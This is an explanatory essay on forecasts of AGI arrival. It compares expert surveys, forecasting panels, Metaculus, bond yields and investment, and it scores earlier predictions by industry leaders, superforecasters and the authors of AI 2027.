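Asking how likely other forecasters thought the nearest equivalent milestone was by the predicted date is a fairer test of an industry prediction than comparing dates alone. For example, Demis Hassabis expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, while a well-known survey of AI researchers gives 2047 for something similar. But 2047 is the researchers' 50% date, and they spread their probability over many decades on either side.

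All the surveys described here were conducted before the advances of autumn 2026, when AI solved famous mathematical problems and METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The forecasters' answers therefore don't take either development into account.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when AI will reach various milestones. The latest round had 1,580 respondents and took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the results in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so expectations had moved earlier again since 2023.

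One of the survey's forecasts has already proved too late. According to Todd, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem like those of the Millennium Prize was about 2054. The same respondents gave the survey's other dates at the same time, so those may also be too late, although mathematics has turned out to suit AI unusually well.

Most comparisons still use the medians from October 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, compared with a 50% date of 2060 a year earlier.

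Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that an analyst has to choose how to fit a curve through each set of three points and how to merge the curves. AI Impacts has usually averaged them, which gives a confident minority a lot of influence. If three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 95%, 20% and 20%, the average is 45%, but the median is 20%.

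### Why two similar questions get dates 69 years apart

Researchers in the 2023 survey also gave estimates for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date is 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. But occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

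*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the two questions went to different participants, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. Both groups came from the same pool of researchers, though, so the gap must come mostly from how AI Impacts asked the questions.

AI Impacts told respondents to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both the question about full automation and the one about "every task". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, suggest that full automation takes longer because it requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the questions weren't intended to differ in that way. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction. A more likely explanation is that people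 who answered the question about full automation first had to date the automation of particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name an occupation that might be among the last to go. People tend to give later dates after thinking about a hard case, and "every task" is abstract enough that respondents can answer without thinking of one.

Neither question closely matches most industry predictions. Both include physical work, which Elon Musk's prediction about "anything digital" leaves out, so they should produce later dates than a question about work done on a computer.

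The wording of a survey question can change the answer even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people how likely a milestone is within a given number of years, and others in what year the probability will reach a given level. Sarma and colleagues report that differences of this kind can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. They add that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and that knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at predicting AGI.

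Their review also mentions the old suspicion that experts always place AGI 15 to 25 years away. The evidence for this is thin, and recent surveys don't fit it well. The 50% date was 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. If experts always predicted the same number of years, the date would have moved one year later, but it moved 13 years earlier.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate probabilistic predictions). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held between 20 April and 11 May.

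LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists forecast whether and when more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a median date of 2050. People often quote the 2050 date without that condition. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Similarly, the experts' conditional 25% chance of AGI by 2039 is roughly a 20% chance overall. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

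The panel also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Superforecasters expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. The superforecasters therefore expected AGI to come almost twenty years after AI could do such tasks. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects little delay once AI can do the work of a research company. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is about what happens after AI meets the benchmarks, rather than when it meets them.

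The experts also expected large effects from AI, even without AGI, so their forecasts are not evidence that AI will change little. On average they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, while the median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by then. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because one is an average and the other a median, and because AI that falls short of LEAP's strict definition of AGI could still transform society.

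LEAP's best-known number caused a different misunderstanding. In 2025 the institute described three scenarios for 2030, and in the "rapid" one AI outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave this only a 23% chance. But the question asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. A panelist could answer 23% because he is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it, in which case he thinks it has almost no chance of winning a majority. Another could answer 23% because he sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its report after criticism.

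The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI progress could soon become three times faster, repeating the progress of 2018 to 2024 in two years. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects. METR's plausible range for the speed-up at Anthropic now reaches threefold, which makes 8% look low, although Anthropic is only one company.

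Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, predict much earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that their median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site's main AGI question requires a single system that can pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on set exam and programming questions. Assembling the car requires robotics, which most definitions of AGI leave out, but a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most jobs. Metaculus has to use tests like these so that people can verify the outcome. Sarma and colleagues think these criteria lead to earlier dates than those from surveys with broader definitions. They also point out that a good record on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

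Company staff expect more of AI than other people do, even when both groups answer the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, dates the answers to August 2026 and gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 other adults.

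Staff see the newest models first, and AI already saves them more time at work than it saves other people. They also chose to work at a company founded on the expectation of powerful AI. The survey can't separate these explanations. But insiders differ among themselves, and some outsiders know the technology well. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, yet 20 of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

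### Placing a prediction among the others

The table gives the forecasts that come closest to what company leaders predict. LEAP's figures include the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

| Forecasters and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | machines able to do every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
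| Metaculus, early 2026 | the website's own AGI tests | median about 2033 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | about 40% by 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Hassabis's forecast of AGI by 2028 or 2029 is the easiest to compare with the surveys. The median LEAP expert gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, which probably implies no more than a few per cent by 2029. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a chance of over 10% by 2029 to a harder milestone that includes physical work. The earlier survey produced the higher probability despite asking the harder question, partly because AI Impacts averages its respondents' answers, whereas LEAP reports the median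 panelist's. On either measure, most surveyed experts considered Hassabis's prediction unlikely, but few could have called it impossible.

His date looks unremarkable next to forecasts made since the autumn. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other forecasters' reactions to METR's findings, including those of many sceptics. These forecasters chose to publish their views, and people who have just changed their minds have more reason to do so. Their views show that informed people are moving towards earlier dates, but not how far the typical researcher has moved.

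Sarma and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that surveys, prediction markets and models, which they call independent methods, have all moved in the same direction. The methods are less independent than they claim, because Metaculus users and the people who build the models both read about METR's chart, and researchers answering surveys have seen the same new systems as everyone else. A striking new AI system can therefore move all the forecasts together even if everyone is overreacting.

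The models also have weaknesses. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when companies could afford as much computing power as a human brain might need to learn what it knows, and got a median of around 2050. Updated versions give dates around 2030. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and the models assume that matching it would be enough for AGI. Extrapolating trends avoids that assumption but can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It also becomes less reliable once companies train their AI systems to do well on what the trend measures.

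### What interest rates can reveal

Investors lose money if they are wrong and survey respondents don't, so some economists prefer to look for beliefs about AI in market prices. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made the best-known version of this argument in 2023. People have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon, or if they expect to be dead. Borrowers must then offer higher interest to attract savings, so expecting either of these outcomes, both of which AI leaders talk about, should raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation).

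The Ramsey formula, a standard result in the economics of saving, puts numbers on this. With a term added for extinction, it is:

r = δ + θg + x

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is how much people prefer having something now to a year later, and g is the growth rate of consumption. θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. In ordinary times, with δ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. If consumption grew that fast, the rate would be 16%. With ordinary growth but a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it would be about 13%.

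Real rates have been far below these levels. The yield on the US government's 30-year inflation-protected bonds was about 2.5% for most of 2025. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from similarly low rates in 2023 that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether good or bad, in the next few decades.

This rules out less than it seems to, because few people are certain about AI and a small chance of a dramatic future has surprisingly little effect on long-term bonds. The table applies the same assumptions to a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. In the middle column, growth either stays at 2% or jumps to 15% after five years and stays there.

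| Probability investors give to the dramatic outcome | 30-year yield if the outcome is explosive growth | 30-year yield if the outcome is extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 7.9% | 8.4% |

The effect is small because a bond is worth most to people in the futures where they still need the money. The payment hardly matters to someone who has become enormously rich, and after extinction there is nobody to receive it. So today's price mostly reflects the futures in which neither happens. Even infinite growth in the middle column would barely change the first four rows.

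A 20% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.7 percentage points to the yield, a change that ordinary events can easily hide. Between late 2021 and late 2023, the same US yield rose from below zero to about 2.5%, mostly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Ten-year bonds are somewhat more sensitive, and the same chance would raise their yield from 3% to 4%. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group do not share Musk's near-certainty, but we can't infer from them whether investors put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 2% or, like Ege Erdil, at 20%.

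Studying how yields change when new AI is released avoids some of the uncertainty about their normal level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term government and corporate bonds typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds did too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the fall means investors expected slower growth in consumption, or thought that extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance had become less likely.

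It would be strange for investors to draw either conclusion from an impressive new model. Prices respond to the difference between news and expectations, so a release that disappoints investors should lower yields even if they still believe in transformative AI. The study also covered few major releases, and investors were reacting to much other news in the weeks after each one.

A deeper objection is that the formula treats the whole population as one person whose consumption grows with the economy. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. People who expect this might save more rather than less, which would lower interest rates just before explosive growth. Andrews and Farboodi's result would then be compatible with investors taking AI very seriously.

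Prices could also fail to reflect what well-informed people believe. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 can bet against long-term bonds, but would have to move an enormous market for prices to reflect that belief, and may lose money for years before being proved right. Someone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction would not expect to live to spend the winnings. Interest rates might also rise because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which would show that they expect demand for AI, but not necessarily superintelligence.

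### Investment as a forecast

Sarma and colleagues put the largest technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year. They treat this spending as an implicit forecast but are wary of it. The biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, so their spending isn't independent evidence for those predictions. A company may also spend because falling behind a rival would be disastrous, even if it doubts that AGI is close.

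Some investors are putting money into companies that seem to need long timelines. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* looks at six start-ups founded by famous researchers, five of which have raised roughly $17 billion between them. It forecasts when each will first have a model among the world's best:

| Start-up | Raised so far | Median date for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
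| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | about $4.6 billion | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines | over $2 billion | January 2032 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | October 2036 |
| Discovery Loop | first round still open | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | about $1 billion | June 2039 |

If OpenAI or Anthropic builds superintelligence before 2030, most of these companies will arrive too late to compete. FutureSearch, which helped produce the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, infers that the latecomers' backers don't believe in recursive self-improvement. But the dates are very uncertain. The range for Safe Superintelligence starts in November 2027, and AMI Labs is pursuing an approach that ordinary model rankings may not capture.

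The inference about the backers is also too strong. Nvidia put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence in a deal that gives the start-up priority access to Nvidia's next chips, so Nvidia is also a supplier. Other backers may hope to sell their shares long before the company has a leading model. Even an investor who must wait needn't think slow progress is likely. If he gives it only a 20% chance, and expects the investment to return ten times his money in that case and nothing otherwise, he still doubles his money on average.

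## Scoring earlier predictions

Nobody can score a forecast for 2028 yet, but many of the people and groups behind these forecasts made earlier ones whose dates have passed. Those are worth checking if they are judged by their original wording and deadlines.

### Sixty years of missed dates

Researchers have predicted human-level AI for almost as long as the field has existed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed and still-open forecasts, starts in 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years; it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who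 co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

The list is weaker evidence against predictions of AGI than it looks. The Archive includes only failed predictions, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. The failures also aren't independent. AGI had not arrived by 2010, so every forecast of it for 1978, 1985, 2000 or 2010 failed, however many people made one. A list compiled the day before AGI arrives would look just as bad. Good claimed only slightly better than even odds, so forecasts as confident as his should fail nearly half the time.

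Some of the Archive's verdicts are also harsh. Andrew Ng said in 2016 that AI could probably automate one-second mental tasks "either now or in the near future", and the Archive gives this a 2021 deadline that he never set. It counts Geoffrey Hinton's radiology prediction as false because the number of radiologists grew. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was certainly bad, but he predicted that deep learning would do better than them within five years, which is a claim about accuracy rather than jobs.

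The list shows that eminent researchers have been sure AGI was near when it wasn't. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and those that had already failed. So an expert's unexplained hunch about the date still deserves little weight. This record is much weaker evidence against a forecast based on measurements. Simon had a few programs that could prove simple theorems and play weak chess, whereas METR has years of data on tasks that companies pay people to do.

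Forecasts based on measured trends can also be wrong. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and was "confident" that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. Computing power grew as he expected, but computers did not gain those abilities. Time horizons are a much better proxy for ability than hardware is, but the horizon that automated research requires is still a guess. Moravec's forecast failed at the equivalent step, estimating how much computing power humanlike abilities require.

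### Musk's prediction for 2025

In April 2024, Musk told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Reuters' *Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans* quotes a looser prediction from the same interview, that AI would be smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years". The first deadline passed at the end of 2025 and the second in April 2026.

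Both predictions are false if "smarter" means better at every kind of thinking. A LessWrong user called jessicata, who scores AI predictions every year, rates the 2025 version "mostly false" because AI's abilities are so uneven. Musk's defenders could reply that the best models already knew more than any human, and his wording is consistent with that meaning of "smarter".

In 2025, Musk said digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". The end of 2026 is now less than four weeks away, and he has in effect abandoned that deadline. In a post on 31 August 2026, he said AI will do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. His deadline moved back 24 months in the 28 months between his April 2024 prediction and that post. He also went from "probably" to "will", though a missed prediction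 should make a forecaster less confident.

### Amodei and the share of code

Amodei made his best-known short-term prediction at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

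If he meant all programming, he was wrong by a wide margin. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues) estimates that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that US developers put on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates that measurement to the end of 2024, shortly before Amodei spoke. Later figures come mostly from surveys. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put AI's share of code at 47%. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives figures from Google and the software company Sonar, and notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

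Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* takes the more charitable reading, that the prediction was about Anthropic. When the deadline arrived in September 2025, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. A few weeks later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research estimated that, on average, AI wrote about half of the code merged into shared codebases.

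Anthropic's later figures are also inconsistent. *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* gave 70–90% in January 2026, but that figure was for code written with Claude's "assistance". That same month, Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%", as Fortune (2026) reported. The company's fullest account, from June, gives more than 80%.

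| Period | What the figure covers | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | US Python functions on GitHub | 29% | Daniotti and colleagues |
| 2025 | code that AI generated or significantly assisted, as estimated by 1,149 professionals | 42% | EconoTimes |
| October 2025 | merged code at Anthropic | about 50% | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | code written with Claude Code's help at Anthropic | 70–90% | Anthropic |
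| April 2026 | new code at Google | 75% | EconoTimes |
| May 2026 | merged code at Anthropic | over 80% | Anthropic |
| 2026 | new code, in JetBrains' survey | 47% | Cross |

Fourteen months after the prediction, the company's official figure was still "more than 80%", and the company would presumably have said "more than 90%" if it could. Even on the charitable reading, what Amodei expected within six months took at least fourteen. But Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so he correctly predicted a very large change, though he expected it too soon.

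Whether the prediction came true depends largely on what is counted. Redwood Research thinks the share might have been close to 90% by October 2025 if one includes scripts that people run once and throw away. Amodei complained that some critics thought the prediction had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. He was right to object, since he had said in his original answer that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. His remark about twelve months can't be proved wrong, because he said only "may".

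Even if the prediction that AI would write 90% of code had clearly come true, it would have shown a smaller gain in productivity than the figure suggests. Redwood Research guesses that engineers' output less than doubles at that level, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

### Powerful AI, and agents at work

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, which no outcome could contradict. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he predicted with "70 or 80 percent" confidence that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and able to do anything a person can do on a computer, would arrive in two, three or "maybe four years". This gives a deadline of March 2029 and a probability, which is rare for a company head.

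Anthropic's submission to the White House that month gave a date of late 2026 or early 2027 for powerful AI, which matches only the early end of the range Amodei gave in the interview. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the submission will have been wrong even though the arrival fell within Amodei's range.

The submission also predicts less than many readers assume. A commenter on jessicata's review points out that it describes AI that has the intellectual abilities of Nobel winners and works on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, whereas Nobel-level discoveries take years. Even so, the forecast looks likely to be wrong. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the forecast covers "most disciplines", and in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

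Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The anonymous scoring site AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), marks this as a miss, which is defensible because general-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025. But according to Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Claude Code was already bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, which suggests that it was doing useful work for companies. Altman didn't specify what would count as joining the workforce, so neither a hit nor a miss can be shown to be the wrong verdict.

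His prediction that AGI will "probably" arrive during the current US president's term runs until January 2029. It has the same weakness, because OpenAI's president already believes the company has reached AGI.

One of OpenAI's predictions was much too cautious. In 2025 the company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. People who collect examples of failed AI hype have no reason to record predictions that were too cautious.

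### What a 2.3% forecast can show

The superforecasters' most famous miss came in a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and subject experts, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42, which met the standard for gold.

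The Brier score is a common way to grade a forecast like this:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. The superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. If no AI had won gold, they would have scored 0.0005.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
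|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | yes | 0.95 |
| Experts in the same tournament | 8.6% | yes | 0.84 |
| Todd: a famous open mathematical problem solved by December 2027 | 7% | yes | 0.86 |
| Amodei: 90% of code within six months, as Redwood Research reads it | 65% | no | 0.42 |
| Aidan McLau: an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | 60% | no | 0.36 |
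| Anyone who answers 50% to everything | 50% | either | 0.25 |

Someone who always says 50% gets a better score (lower is better) than every forecaster in the table, but only because the table consists of notable misses. If the superforecasters gave an event a 2.3% chance and it didn't happen, they would score almost 0, while a 50% forecast would still score 0.25.

One bad score is weak evidence about a forecaster. The tournament had 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. If these had been 38 unrelated events, each with a true probability of 2.3%, there would have been a 59% chance (1 − 0.977^38) of at least one happening. But the result does matter when there is a rival forecast. Someone who had said 50% gave the outcome about 22 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. A reader who had considered the superforecasters' view ten times as credible as the rival's should now consider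 the rival's about twice as credible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts on the tournament's short-run questions, which doesn't suggest that they are generally bad at forecasting. They also don't always underestimate technology, since both groups expected far too much of climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

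### Forecasts of mathematics and benchmarks

Forecasters' other AI predictions were also mostly too late, which suggests that the Olympiad forecast was not an isolated mistake. The surveyed AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like those of the Millennium Prize, some 28 years too late.

A median alone can't be given a Brier score, because it doesn't show how the forecaster spread the probability across other dates. A researcher with a median of 2054 could have given 3% or 20% to a solution by 2026. McLau's forecast was much closer than that median. jessicata correctly marks it false, but AI solved such a problem within a year of his deadline. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, did hardly better than the superforecasters had done on the Olympiad.

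Todd also compares the LEAP panel's forecasts with what happened. He is a member and gives his own answers for the first two questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
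| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most of the panel) | passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These five errors may have only one or two causes. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and every forecast made that way was too low.

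In Epoch AI's survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of the year was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Most LEAP panelists expected a lower score even at the end of 2026. But Epoch AI's respondents underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points, and they overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, predicting 88% when the best model got 81%.

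Sceptics have had successes too. Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would be able to do more than four of the tasks he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. jessicata scores this as correct, although a commenter thinks AI could probably already do one of the hardest, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Marcus was much less accurate about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted world-class AI mathematicians within about a year. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was off by a couple of months at most.

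### Who has been closest

In October 2026 Todd compared how different groups' predictions had held up over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when leaders predict something within six months, it is reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

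The correction works fairly well for Amodei's prediction about code if the prediction refers to Anthropic, but badly if it refers to programming in general, where AI's share of code was still around half after 18 months. The correction also fits a 2025 prediction, recorded by jessicata, that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of that year. The best model at that point scored 37.2%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% with tools.

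The rule allows a lot of extra time for longer forecasts. Musk gave AI about 20 months in April 2024, and three times that runs until April 2029, so by Todd's rule he may still turn out to have been only a little too optimistic. Minsky's eight years would have become 24, and he would still have been wrong in 1994. Todd derived the rule from a period when progress was speeding up, and people who always predict fast progress look accurate in such a period.

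AI Forecast Ledger gives a much less favorable account, with only one of its five settled forecasts correct, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. The two accounts can be reconciled because the Ledger picks "the loudest public predictions" and marks each as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true eight months late counts the same as one that never comes true. Its method is better for readers who want to know whether to believe a stated deadline, but those deciding how soon to prepare for something should care more about how late the predictions were.

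### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* is easier to score than anything the company leaders have said, because it contains dated numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

The predictions varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario at that point. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as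 in the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they published, which contained an error.

The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the lower figure as their headline, which makes it harder to accuse them of grading themselves generously. They also found most of their own qualitative predictions on pace, but the wording of those predictions leaves more room for interpretation. For instance, they count the description of coding agents as fairly accurate, even though people used agents through chat programs such as Slack less than the story suggested.

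A slower pace means later dates. The story begins in April 2025 and goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, from about month 21 to month 33. At 65% of that pace, those milestones would fall in months 32 and 51, or late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would fall in months 28 and 44, or August 2027 and December 2028. When the authors allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the 65% version moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

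This calculation stretches the scenario's whole timeline by one factor, but only the early part has been tested. In 2025 the scenario's AI was still improving at roughly the ordinary rate. The prediction that AI research will then speed itself up is separate, and a good grade for 2025 provides very little evidence about it.

Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described AI's development year by year. Its admirers, including his co-authors on *AI 2027*, credit it with anticipating models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on exports of AI chips. This impressive list is a reason to take his later scenario more seriously than one by someone without a forecasting record. But admirers remember the correct predictions, just as the Archive records only the failures.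 People also remember this scenario among all those written in 2021 partly because it turned out well.

### From benchmarks to superintelligence

Being right about one kind of AI question has not made forecasters right about others. Open Philanthropy examined a Metaculus tournament that paid people for accuracy and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Respondents to the 2016 survey of AI experts did well on average across 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* calls their overall expectations "just right". Todd and most of the LEAP panel greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, but correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

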